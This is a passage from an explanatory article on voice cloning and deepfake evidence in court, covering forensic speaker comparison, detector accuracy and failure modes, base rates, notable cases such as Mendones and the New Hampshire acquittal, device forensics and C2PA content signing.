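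The casework test involved one examiner, one voice-comparison program and four speakers, so it cannot show how often such mistakes happen. The examiner knew to look for synthetic speech, so mistakes might be more common in routine work. The ElevenLabs clones date from 2024, and clones from current services may well be harder to detect.

### Three explanations for a close match

Examiners have traditionally considered whether a similar voice came from the known speaker or from another person. Now it could also be a clone. The numbers below are invented to show how much this third possibility matters for the contractor's voicemail.

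| Who or what produced the voicemail | Probability of finding this degree of similarity |
|---|---|
| The client | 0.5 |
| Another person | 0.0005 |
| A clone of the client's voice | 0.4 |

The similarity is 1,000 times as probable (0.5 ÷ 0.0005) if the client left the message as if another person did, but only 1.25 times as probable (0.5 ÷ 0.4) as if the message were a clone. An examiner who reported the ratio of 1,000 would be correct about how strongly the match counts against another human speaker, but the match would be only weak evidence against a clone.

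These invented numbers are close to the results of the Czech test. All four genuine recordings scored above 3, and so did three of the four wholly synthetic ElevenLabs recordings. The ratio of those two rates is 1.3, but eight recordings are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Even a small chance of cloning greatly weakens the evidence that the client left the message. Suppose that, if she did not leave it, there is a 99% chance that another person spoke and a 1% chance that someone used a clone of her voice. The probability of the similarity is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.0045. Dividing 0.5 by this gives a likelihood ratio of about 111 instead of 1,000. If the chance of a clone is 50%, the ratio falls to about 2.5.

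Better voice-comparison software would hardly help. Even if it never confused the client with another person, making the probability in the second row of the table zero, a 1% chance of a clone would still keep the ratio down to 125. An examiner cannot estimate the chance of a clone from the recording. It depends on who had a sample of her voice, who had a reason to clone it, and what the phone records show, which are matters for the judge or jury.

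*The Voiceprint Fallacy* recommends that examiners consider artificial generation alongside the two traditional explanations. It also argues that they should ask whether a recording is a clone of a particular person, not only whether it is synthetic. Its lead author, Tianle Yang, and colleagues published a method for this in 2025. They measured individual speech sounds, as examiners already do, and used likelihood ratios to compare genuine speech with clones. The differences varied by speaker, so a sound that reveals a clone of one person may not reveal a clone of another.

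This approach lets an examiner tell the court which sounds differ, and the other side can check them. However, other research that *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites found that the most revealing sounds also depend on the cloning program. An examiner often will not know which program made a clone, and a method that works on one program's clones may fail on another's.

Malinka and colleagues want examiners to report separately on whose voice the recording resembles and whether a machine produced it. Examiners could include a deepfake detector's score only if their laboratory had tested and calibrated the detector on recordings like those in the case. Otherwise, they should report that their finding on the recording's origin is inconclusive. In the contractor's case, the examiner would tell the court that the voice is very unlikely to be another person's, but that the examiner does not know whether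 it is a clone.

### From voiceprints to Rule 702

Courts have trusted voice experts too much before. In 1944, two researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote a classified report on identifying enemy speakers from intercepted radio messages. They used spectrograms, which show a sound's energy across time and frequency. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, the researchers called the work preliminary and knew that a person's voice varied. They also proposed recording how common each feature was among speakers, an early version of the reasoning behind likelihood ratios.

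Lawrence Kersta promoted a much simpler method in 1962. He placed spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side and judged by eye whether they matched. He reported that 99.65% of identifications were correct, but the speaker in those tests was always one of a fixed group. He called the method voiceprint identification, a name that suggested a voice was as distinctive as a fingerprint.

In *People v. King* in 1968, seven defence witnesses from relevant fields opposed Kersta's claims. He admitted that his opinions were entirely subjective, and a California appeals court ruled his method too uncertain for criminal cases. Other courts were more willing to accept it. Morrison and Thompson cite a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999 in which 22 admitted expert voice comparisons and 15 excluded them.

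The dispute continued after larger studies. Researchers at Michigan State University had 29 examiners make nearly 35,000 comparisons. In conditions resembling casework, the examiners wrongly matched different speakers about 6% of the time and ruled out the right speaker about 13% of the time. In 1979 the National Research Council urged great caution, and the FBI stopped using voiceprinting in court. The *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, states that the wider field has rejected earlier beliefs that voiceprinting is valid. A federal identity-fraud statute still lists a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data.

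*The Voiceprint Fallacy* argues that the idea of a voiceprint was wrong, as well as the method, because nobody has found a stable pattern that belongs to one voice alone. Modern speaker representations do not provide one either, because they also reflect the words, the microphone and the speaker's age. Some people also remain hard to recognise through several generations of software. Even if every voice had a unique pattern, a cloning program might copy it.

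In US federal courts, Rule 702 now requires the side offering an expert to show the judge that the testimony will more likely than not help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone had tested a method, how often it was wrong, whether other scientists had reviewed it, what standards governed it and whether the field accepted it.

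In *United States v. Angleton* in 2003, a federal judge in Texas excluded a spectrogram comparison offered by the defence, partly because its error rate was unknown and varied with the conditions. Morrison and Thompson found no reported case between then and 2017 in which such evidence survived a *Daubert* challenge.

Courts have more reason to admit evidence from automatic systems, because examiners can measure the systems' errors. In 2015, a federal court in New York held a long hearing on one such system in *United States v. Ahmed*, a terrorism case. The prosecution's expert had combined the system's output with his own listening and measurements. The case ended in a plea deal before the judge ruled. Morrison and Thompson criticise the testimony and argue that courts should require tests under conditions like those in the case before them. Morrison had advised one of the defence teams,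 but many researchers in the field now make the same demand.

Some judges have doubted that juries need an expert. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded one because jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices themselves. Later research contradicts this, at least for unfamiliar voices. Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics software outperforms humans in courtroom setting* describes a study Morrison co-wrote, in which forensic software did better than listeners.

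State rules vary, and when Morrison and Thompson wrote, courts in California and New York still mainly considered whether a method was generally accepted in its field. Outside the United States, a practice direction for criminal courts in England and Wales draws on Rule 702 and *Daubert*, which have also influenced decisions in Canada and New Zealand. An Australian court has heard likelihood-ratio evidence about voices in a trial over a $150 million telephone fraud.

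Practice varies more elsewhere. Under a 2017 standard from China's Ministry of Public Security, examiners compare "voiceprint features" and choose one of five conclusions, ranging from the same speaker to different speakers. Japan's police research institute still describes its work as identification by voiceprint, and a state forensic laboratory in India likens the voice to a fingerprint.

It is harder to call an examiner with tested software under Rule 702 than a neighbour who has heard a voice two or three times under Rule 901(b)(5), because the expert's testimony has to meet a higher standard of proof. Neither rule automatically requires a witness to show any ability to tell a person from a clone, though a judge could demand this of an examiner under Rule 702.

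If the client has shown some reason to suspect a clone, existing law gives the judge grounds to admit the voice comparison but bar the examiner from telling the jury that the client spoke. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* in 1999, the Supreme Court held that judges must ask whether an expert's method is reliable for the particular conclusion the expert draws. An examiner who has tested a system only on human speakers has good grounds for saying that the voice on the voicemail is probably the client's and not another person's. To say that the client left the message, the examiner would also need tests on clones.

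## Proving that a recording is synthetic and the New Hampshire acquittal of 2026

Forensic voice examiners cannot reliably identify a clone, but a New Hampshire criminal law requires prosecutors to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a recording is a deepfake. That is far stricter than either standard in Rule 104. The first case under the law ended in an acquittal in September 2026.

The defendant, Jaxen Cole, posted videos of his motorcycle stunts on social media. In February 2025, according to the indictments, he posted video from the body camera of John Skehan, a Laconia police officer, with the officer's voice digitally altered. The charges concerned only the audio. In the clip, according to the Laconia Daily Sun, the officer asks Cole whether he had a reason for "taking off" up a hill, then appears to tell him "you are obviously the best at what you do" and to praise a video of him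 riding through snow.

Martin reported the verdict on September 14 in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, presents the acquittal as a sign of how hard it has become to prove that content is AI-generated. That may be right, but the law's wording and the pretrial arguments suggest other explanations that are at least as likely.

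### What the New Hampshire charge required

Both charges came under the State of New Hampshire's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, a section of the criminal code that took effect on January 1, 2025. On the facts alleged, the prosecution had to prove that:

- Cole knowingly created, distributed or presented a likeness of an identifiable person.
- The likeness was a deepfake, because someone had digitally altered the officer's voice so that he appeared to say something he had never said.
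- Cole's purpose was to embarrass or harass the officer, or to harm him in one of the other ways the law lists, such as damaging his reputation.

The law's definition of a deepfake does not mention AI, so someone who rearranged the officer's real words with ordinary editing software could also break the law. AI matters mainly in one exception, which covers material that depends substantially on a person's ability to impersonate someone without AI. If Cole had claimed that a friend did an impression of the officer, the prosecution might have needed to show that a machine produced the voice.

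The prosecution also had a simpler way to prove the alteration than analysing the sound, because the police had the original body-camera footage. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that they declined to release it while the case was pending. Anyone who listened to both versions could hear which words had changed, and the officer could testify that he never said the new ones. The newspaper's reports before the trial mention no deepfake detector.

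In public, Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, said that his conduct was satire or parody, which the law exempts and which she argued the state and federal constitutions protect. The prosecutor, Alexander Smeaton, said Cole had used AI to humiliate an officer "for likes on social media".

A not-guilty verdict does not include reasons. Jurors who were certain that the voice was fake could still have acquitted Cole because they thought the video was a joke, or because they doubted that he meant to harm the officer by making him appear to give a compliment.

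In June 2025, another New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer over robocalls that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice, even though he had admitted creating them, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer made the calls before the deepfake law took effect, so his trial involved other charges.

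The client who disputes the contractor's voicemail is in a harder position than the prosecutor was, because if the voicemail is a clone, there is no original to compare it with. If neither the file's history nor the phone records settle the matter, she may turn to a deepfake detector.

### How a detector produces a score

A deepfake detector takes a recording and returns a number. Many research systems process about four seconds of sound at a time, in three steps.

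The first step turns the sound into features, which are measurements that might differ between human and synthetic speech. Older detectors use measurements that engineers chose, such as the energy in each frequency band. Newer ones often use a self-supervised speech model, a large network that has learned the regularities of speech from unlabeled recordings. During training, engineers hide short stretches of sound, and the network has to pick out what belongs in each gap. Meta's XLS-R, for example, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. It turns every 20 milliseconds of a recording into a list of about a thousand numbers.

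Next, a classifier, usually a smaller network, combines these features into a single score. Developers train it on recordings they have labelled genuine or synthetic until synthetic recordings tend to score high and genuine ones low.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, and a recording that scores above it counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

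Self-supervised models greatly improved detectors' results on standard tests. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0 and data augmentation* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) reported equal error rates of 0.8% on speech sent over telephone networks and 2.9% on speech compressed for storage. An equal error rate of 0.8% means that the detector can be set to miss 0.8% of synthetic recordings and wrongly flag 0.8% of genuine ones.

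Such figures can make a detector look more accurate than it would be in use. Researchers calculate the equal error rate after the test, when they know which recordings were synthetic and can find the threshold that makes the two error rates equal. A court or a bank has to set the threshold beforehand. If telephone noise pushes all the scores up, a threshold that flagged 3% of genuine recordings in the laboratory might flag 20% of genuine calls.

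### Why detectors fail outside the laboratory

A classifier learns whatever separates genuine from synthetic recordings in its training data, and this may have little to do with speech. In the data for a 2019 competition, the genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a model only on the length of the opening silence, and it was right up to 85% of the time. When they trained an established type of detector on recordings with the silences trimmed, its equal error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

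This is one reason detectors often fail on cloning programs that were not in their training data. A detector may have learned to recognize a faint buzz from one program's decoder that other programs may not produce. For *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller, Czempin and colleagues collected about 38 hours of genuine and fake recordings of politicians and celebrities from the internet. One widely used detector, RawNet2, had an equal error rate of a few per cent on the competition data and about 34% on the new recordings.

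Compression makes detection less reliable because it discards detail that listeners barely notice, and that detail may contain the traces of synthesis. An ordinary telephone line carries almost nothing above 4,000 hertz, so any trace above that frequency is lost before the voicemail system records the call. Some newer compression methods also rebuild speech with a neural decoder much like the one in a cloning program. A detector could then flag a genuine call as synthetic because a machine did generate the sound, even though the words and voice were the caller's own.

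Background noise can hide the same traces. Removing the noise is risky because the software may leave traces of its own.

Re-recording combines several of these problems and takes no skill. Someone plays the clone through a loudspeaker and records it with another device, so the file contains a real room's echo and a real microphone's distortion. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues did this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The equal error rate of the best of six detectors rose from 4.7% to 18.2%, and retraining that detector with simulated room echoes lowered the rate only to 11%. A person who wanted to deceive the contractor could hold a laptop up to a phone and play the clone into the client's voicemail or the contractor's.

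Partly edited recordings are also hard to detect, because if a detector gives one score for a whole file, a single cloned sentence may barely change it, much as it barely changed the likelihood ratios in the Czech casework test. Luong, Li and colleagues (2024) built *LlamaPartialSpoof*, a collection of wholly and partly fake speech, on which existing detectors achieved an equal error rate of 24.5% at best.

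Scoring short passages separately can help find an inserted sentence, but it gives the detector more chances to be wrong. A one-minute recording contains 15 four-second passages. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine passages, and the errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, chance of flagging at least one passage in a wholly genuine recording. The errors are probably not independent, since the same microphone and room affect every passage, so the true figure could be lower. An expert who points to one suspicious passage should still say how many passages the software checked.

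A detector of synthetic speech may miss a spliced recording. If someone assembles "go ahead with the work" from words the client really spoke, the recording is fabricated but may contain no synthetic speech.

### Benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

Two benchmarks from this period give very different impressions of how well detectors work.

The first, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), was a competition that used speech from about 2,000 people and 32 attack methods. Some of the attacks altered the sound to fool detectors, and the organisers also put recordings through several kinds of compression. Their stronger baseline detector had an equal error rate of 29%. The best entry trained only on the supplied data reduced this to 8.6%, and the best entry that could also use outside data and self-supervised models reduced it to 2.6%.

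The second, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025), used material that people had come across in 2024, collected from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a site where anyone could submit suspected deepfakes. It included 56.5 hours of audio. Open-source audio detectors that had done well on older tests did far worse on this one. The measure of how well their scores separated real from fake, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell by 48%, which would leave a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, and the best was right about 89% of the time on audio.

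The competition recordings were varied, but the organisers made them under known conditions, and entrants could train on related material. Social media clips have music, several speakers, unknown editing and repeated compression. A disputed voicemail would probably be cleaner, but nobody would know which program had made it, so the 2.6% is too optimistic for a court to rely on.

Researchers have since tried to close the gap with much larger and more recent training sets. *AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,500 hours of synthetic speech made with 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders, which are programs that turn a compact description of speech into sound. Detectors trained on earlier collections often flagged human voices as synthetic when they differed from the voices in the training data. Training on the new collection cut error rates by 44% to 52%. The lowest error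 rate on the internet recordings of politicians and celebrities was 4.2%, compared with 34% for RawNet2 three years earlier.

This is progress, but those internet recordings date from 2022 or before, so the test measures how well a 2025 detector catches old fakes. The Voxtral and Qwen3-TTS reports appeared in 2026, after all of these benchmarks. A detector's error rate on clones made with those programs could be higher or lower than 4.2%, and a party who relies on a detector would need to have it tested on them. Because the test would have to be repeated as new programs appear, a published error rate would go out of date sooner than one for comparing human speakers.

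### How the share of fakes changes what a flag means

Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic recordings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Someone runs it on 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are synthetic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged recordings, or about 15%, are synthetic. The detector rarely flags a genuine recording, but there are 99 genuine recordings for each synthetic one, so false alarms outnumber correct detections.

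If 5,000 recordings are synthetic and 5,000 are genuine, the same detector flags 4,500 of the synthetic ones and 250 of the genuine ones, so about 95% of the flagged recordings are synthetic. The base rate, which is the share of synthetic recordings among all those checked, rose from 1% to 50%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers more quickly. Synthetic recordings are flagged at 18 times the rate of genuine ones (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds that a recording is synthetic by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. Even odds become 18 to 1, or about 95%.

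A recording that the detector does not flag may still be synthetic. Only about 0.1% of the unflagged recordings in the first batch are synthetic, but in the second batch 500 out of 5,250 are, or nearly 10%. The contractor therefore could not prove that the voicemail is genuine just by showing that a detector did not flag it.

Nobody knows the base rate of fakes among recordings disputed in court. It is probably higher than among recordings in general, because people have some reason for challenging a recording. But it would fall if more litigants took advantage of the liar's dividend and called genuine recordings fake. A detector's flag would then be weaker evidence of a deepfake, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

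In a particular case, the judge or jury can start from the other evidence instead of a general base rate. If the phone records and the client's dealings with the contractor suggest a 10% chance that the voice is a clone, a flag from this detector raises that chance to about 67%. If they suggest 1%, the flag raises it to only about 15%. Both results assume that the detector's 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate hold for voicemails like this one, and the benchmarks give good reason to doubt that.

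### Reading a score of "86% fake"

Many detectors report a percentage instead of a flag. If the client's lawyer uploads the voicemail to a website and gets back "86% fake", the score does not mean there is an 86% chance that the message is a fabrication, although that is the natural reading. It also does not mean that 86% of the message is synthetic or that the detector is right 86% of the time.

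The percentage usually comes from a formula that converts the classifier's output to a number between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make it a probability. Neural networks often give extreme scores even when they are wrong, especially on material unlike their training data. The mix of recordings used in training can also affect the score. About nine in ten of the training recordings in the 2019 competition were synthetic, so a detector trained on them could lean towards "fake" if its developer did not correct for the imbalance.

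A developer can calibrate a detector's scores so that 86 of every 100 test recordings that score 86% are synthetic. But that percentage holds only where synthetic recordings are as common as they were in the test. If half the test recordings were synthetic, a score of 86% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.86 ÷ 0.14, or about 6. If only 1% of recordings were synthetic, about 6% of those scoring 86% would be synthetic.

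The likelihood ratio itself is more useful to a court. A laboratory could estimate it much as examiners calibrate voice-comparison software, by running the detector on genuine and cloned voicemails like the disputed one. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 clones and 10 of 1,000 genuine voicemails score close to 86%. The score is then three times as probable for a clone as for a genuine message. An expert could report that ratio and leave the judge or jury to decide how likely it is that the disputed voicemail is a clone.

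An expert who testified about such a score would have to satisfy Rule 702, and a separate draft federal rule covers AI output that a party offers without an expert. In either case, the other side should ask how many detectors the party tried. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will flag a genuine voicemail is about 40%. A client who did leave the message could upload it to one detection website after another until one labeled it fake, and bring only that result to court.

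## Fabricated recordings that reached court in California and Texas

In 2025, California judge Victoria Kolakowski identified two fabricated videos of a witness without a forensic examiner or a deepfake detector. She compared the videos with a seemingly genuine recording of the same witness, questioned the people who had filed them, and dismissed their case. In Texas, false audiovisual material from an informant led to the indictment of an innocent person, and the record of that person's case contains no ruling on whether the material was genuine.

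### The supposed witness in Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield over housing. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, which lets a party win without a trial if the important facts are not in real dispute. Their exhibits included videos in which a woman named Geri Haas appeared to testify.

The judge became suspicious of two of the videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, because the woman's face hardly moved and the footage looped. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a jarring cut before the same movements begin again. The judge compared the videos with exhibit 36, which showed Haas in what looked like a real conversation. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), she found the accent, cadence, volume, choice of words and pauses "vastly different".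 The voice in the suspect videos was monotone and ran on where a speaker would normally pause, and the mouth movements did not match the words. She concluded that whoever appeared in them was not the woman in exhibit 36.

The fake failed this comparison because it was a poor copy. A good clone would have had Haas's accent, and listeners usually mistake such a clone for the real person. The comparison also relied on exhibit 36, which came from the same plaintiffs. If that had been fake too, the comparison would have shown only that the two fakes differed. A nervous witness reading from a script could also speak in a flat voice with few pauses.

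The judge relied on the plaintiffs' statements as well as her own ear. At a hearing on June 12, Maridol Mendones mentioned that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not reach them. On July 11 the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. In her answers, which Berman quotes at length, Maridol Mendones declared that AI had played a part in all the videos marked 6A to 6D, and blamed Haas for supplying the testimonial. After that admission, the dispute was mostly about who had made the videos and whether the plaintiffs had known.

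The judge found it unbelievable that AI on Haas's phone explained the robotic woman in the video, because the phone was too old to run Apple's AI features. The metadata for exhibit 6A, which is information stored in the file about how and when a device made it, listed the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running version 12.5.5 of Apple's operating system. Apple's AI features, Apple Intelligence, need a much newer phone and version 18 of the system.

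This reasoning is weaker than it looks. An iPhone 6 Plus can run version 12.5.5, and its owner could have used an AI service on a website or another computer. The better argument is that a camera cannot film a synthetic witness directly, so either someone had pointed the phone at a screen showing the fake or the metadata was false. The judge suspected that someone had added to the metadata later, because it contained entries that metadata does not usually include, such as a copyright claim.

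Berman compares the ruling with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a 2021 New York case in which the plaintiff produced a harassing text message supposedly displayed on her iPhone 5. A defence expert showed that the phone's operating system could not have displayed the emoji in the message. That ruled out the plaintiff's account of the image itself, so it was stronger proof than the age of the phone in *Mendones*, which ruled out only one way of making the video.

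Other exhibits had visible faults. One doorbell-camera picture showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. Two screenshots, supposedly from Instagram and a Zoom group chat, seemed to show the same messaging program. The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin call the Haas video incredibly primitive by current standards. To show this, they publish a more convincing version made with a popular consumer program. A judge who catches only fakes like the original learns little about how many others went undetected.

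### Dismissal and other sanctions

Judge Kolakowski issued a tentative ruling against the plaintiffs, who contested it but did not attend the hearing on September 9, 2025. She then dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. In November she refused to reconsider.

Her authority came from section 128.7 of the California Code of Civil Procedure, as the law firm DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025) explains. Under that section, people who file papers certify that their factual claims have evidentiary support and that they are not filing for an improper purpose. The judge also considered the state's laws on perjury and forgery, but declined to refer the plaintiffs to the district attorney. She thought a referral would be too severe and would not offer much of a remedy in the civil case.

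The judge decided against excluding the fakes and letting the case continue, because other fabricated exhibits might get past her or the defendants. She called such a sanction "effectively toothless" without better safeguards.

An invented example shows why exclusion alone may not deter a forger. Suppose the contractor from the first section has honest claims worth $20,000 against his client and could forge the voicemail to win another $4,000. He expects a 30% chance of being caught. If the judge would only exclude the voicemail, he gains an average of $2,800 (0.7 × $4,000) by forging it. If the judge would dismiss his whole case, he also loses an average of $6,000 (0.3 × $20,000) from his honest claims, which leaves him $3,200 worse off on average.

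Dismissal deters him less as clones improve. If his chance of being caught falls to 10%, the forgery on average gains him $3,600 and costs him $2,000. Dismissal does nothing to deter a contractor who has no honest claims to lose. Only the fear of a fine or prosecution would deter him. A judge also can't punish a defendant who forges a recording by dismissing the case, but courts can impose comparable penalties, such as entering judgment for the other side.

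Before imposing severe sanctions, a court should also consider who made the fake. If a stranger cloned the client's voice and left the message, the contractor would be offering the recording in good faith. The court should exclude the recording if it discovers this, but the contractor has done nothing to deserve losing his other claims. Judge Kolakowski dismissed the *Mendones* case because she found that the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted false evidence.

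### The informant in United States v. Hernandez

The Texas case became more widely known after one judge mentioned it in a survey of federal judges. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, then looked up the record and summarised it in a memo in the U.S. Courts agenda book for May 2026. An informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss that person's case but did not explain why. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court at sentencing in January 2026.

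The memo mentions the case among disputes over deepfakes but describes the material only as false. It does not mention a voice or identify generative AI as the method, and ordinary editing, a staged scene or a misleading label could also produce false audiovisual evidence. The case is evidence that fabricated material can lead to an indictment, but it is not a proven case of voice cloning.

In *Mendones* the judge examined the exhibits herself before ruling. Federal indictments, by contrast, usually come from a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence without a judge or defence lawyer in the room. They decide only whether there is probable cause, a lower standard than a trial jury must apply. Under Rule 1101 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the authentication requirement in Rule 901 does not apply to grand jury proceedings. Even a much stricter Rule 901 would therefore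 not protect the accused until later in the case.

Someone must have discovered that the material was false, perhaps through a forensic test that never appeared in the court file. Because the file records no test, other courts cannot learn from the case how investigators found the fabrication, or why they had not found it before the indictment.

The harm can come even earlier, at an arrest. Heaton and colleagues describe a Florida woman who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors dropped the charges eight months later. These cases first harmed the person accused, while *Mendones* mostly harmed the people who filed the fakes, although the defendants and the court spent months dealing with them.

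### Checking a recording without relying on the voice

To trace a recording's origin, an investigator can start with the file itself, because programs and devices arrange and compress data in characteristic ways. An iPhone's voice recorder, for example, saves a different kind of file from WhatsApp's voice messages. If someone says that a file came straight from the recorder but its structure matches an editing program, that explanation is wrong or incomplete.

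According to an article quoted in the U.S. Courts agenda book, this kind of examination is easier to reproduce and defend in court than a deepfake detector's score, because file structures stay fairly stable while detectors keep changing. That is a fair point, but the examination alone may not show whether a recording is genuine. A file may look unusual because it passed innocently through a messaging service or a backup, and a forger who knows what examiners expect can write false metadata. In *Mendones*, the metadata listed a plausible phone and operating system for a video that neither had produced in the normal way.

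The device that made the recording usually contains more evidence. An examiner makes a complete copy of its storage, called a forensic image, and calculates a hash, a short string of characters computed from the copy's contents. Any change to the copy produces a different hash, so both sides can later confirm that they are working from the same copy. The examiner can then check whether the recording program's database lists the file, whether the file's dates match other activity on the device, and whether earlier or edited versions remain. A new recording made on the same device shows what a genuine file from it should look like.

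Courts do not always grant such access, because a phone also holds a lot of other private information. In a lawsuit against Ticketmaster, a customer named Madrigal testified that she had sent relevant screenshots and messages to relatives, but the company said she had handed over only a one-page document without basic metadata. She opposed an examination of her phone and proposed seven conditions in case the court ordered one. JD Supra's *Motion to Compel Forensic Image of Cell Phone* reports that the court granted the company's request in part. A similar order could let an examiner look for the contractor's voicemail without reading his family's messages.

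A chain of custody covers what happened to a file after someone collected it. If an officer calculates a hash on the first day and an expert gets the same hash a year later, nobody has altered the file in between. The matching hashes don't show whether the recording was genuine to begin with, since someone could have fabricated it before giving it to the officer.

When an organisation made the recording, a witness can also describe the system that produced it. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a plaintiff claimed that a casino and the Las Vegas police had added words he never said to their footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police department's systems administrator swore that the department could not add sound or pictures, and an analyst for the casino's owner concluded that the casino's files were authentic. The plaintiff offered nothing in reply. The federal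 court in Nevada viewed the footage and found no sign of alteration.

The defendant in *United States v. Martinez* (2026) wanted to inspect the equipment that had captured his wiretapped calls, arguing that some recordings were altered or AI-generated. A federal court in California refused, reasoning that prosecutors could authenticate the calls under Rule 901(b)(9), which allows evidence that a process or system produces accurate results, and that the defendant could still make his argument to the jury. Such evidence is convincing when the organisation running the system has no reason to cheat, but if that organisation is accused of altering the recording, an outside examination would be more convincing than its employees' word.

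The telephone company may have the best evidence about the contractor's voicemail. Its records can show which number called, when, and for how long. If the call lasted 32 seconds, including a 12-second greeting, but the contractor offers a 24-second voicemail, the message is four seconds too long for the call. A cloned sentence approving the work would last about four seconds. A careful forger could cut four seconds elsewhere in the message, but the company might still have the original on its server.

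Call records also have limits. A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, so records from the client's own phone company are better evidence that the call came from her line. Even those records don't show who was holding her phone, or whether the sound came from a person or a loudspeaker.

### Signing a recording when a device makes it

All these checks are attempts to reconstruct a file's history afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has developed a standard for attaching a signed history, called "content credentials", to the file from the start.

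A microphone or phone that supports signing at capture calculates a hash of the audio. It puts the hash into a statement that can also include the time and the device's model, then signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device's secure storage. The signature, the statement and a certificate go into the file. The certificate identifies the company or product that the key belongs to and contains a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to create one.

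A program checking the recording later goes through three steps:

1. It calculates the hash of the audio again and compares it with the hash in the signed statement. If someone has inserted a sentence, the two will differ.
2. It uses the public key to check the signature on the statement. If someone has replaced the old hash with a new one to hide the edit, this check will fail.
3. It checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate and had not withdrawn it. Without this step, a forger could create a new pair of keys and sign the file under a manufacturer's name.

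An independent time-stamping service can also sign the file's hash, which proves the recording existed by a certain time even if the phone's clock was wrong. Editing programs that support the standard add a signed statement about each change and keep a reference to the earlier statement. Other programs may remove the credentials.

If all the checks succeed, the audio has not changed since someone with access to that key signed it. This would be very useful against an edited voicemail. But the other details are only as trustworthy as the device and its maker. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture from another camera.

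A signature also cannot show that a human being made the sound. If someone plays a clone of the client's voice through a loudspeaker, a phone with a perfectly secure key will sign the recording, and the signature will be accurate because the phone did record that sound at that time. LiveWire's recording in *Burnley* had the same limitation.

Some AI companies attach credentials to the files their services produce, which can help identify a clone if the credentials are still there. A forger can remove them or use a downloaded program that never adds them. In its basic form, a C2PA credential is a signature attached to the file, whereas a watermark is a signal hidden in the sound itself that may survive when a program converts the file. The article in the U.S. Courts agenda book describes C2PA's method as "cryptographic watermarking" and refers to media files being required to carry the data,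 although the standard is voluntary.

Signing at capture has come mainly to cameras. Leica introduced it in a camera in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones began signing photographs in 2025. The standard also covers common audio formats, including WAV and MP3, but the number of voice recordings that carry credentials in 2026 is unclear and probably very small.

A court therefore should not read much into a missing signature. If 1% of genuine recordings are signed and no fakes are, a missing signature raises the odds that a recording is fake by only about 1%, because 99% of genuine recordings lack one too. If 95% of genuine recordings were signed, only 5% would lack a signature, so a missing one would multiply the odds of a fake by 20 and be a good reason to ask for an explanation.

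Ordinary telephone calls are especially hard to cover because the network carries the sound without attached credentials. Even if the client's phone signed its copy of her message, the signature would not reach the contractor. His voicemail provider could sign the message as it arrived, which would let him prove that he had not edited it. He would still need other evidence that the client had made the call.

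## Who must prove a recording is real, in New York and Iowa

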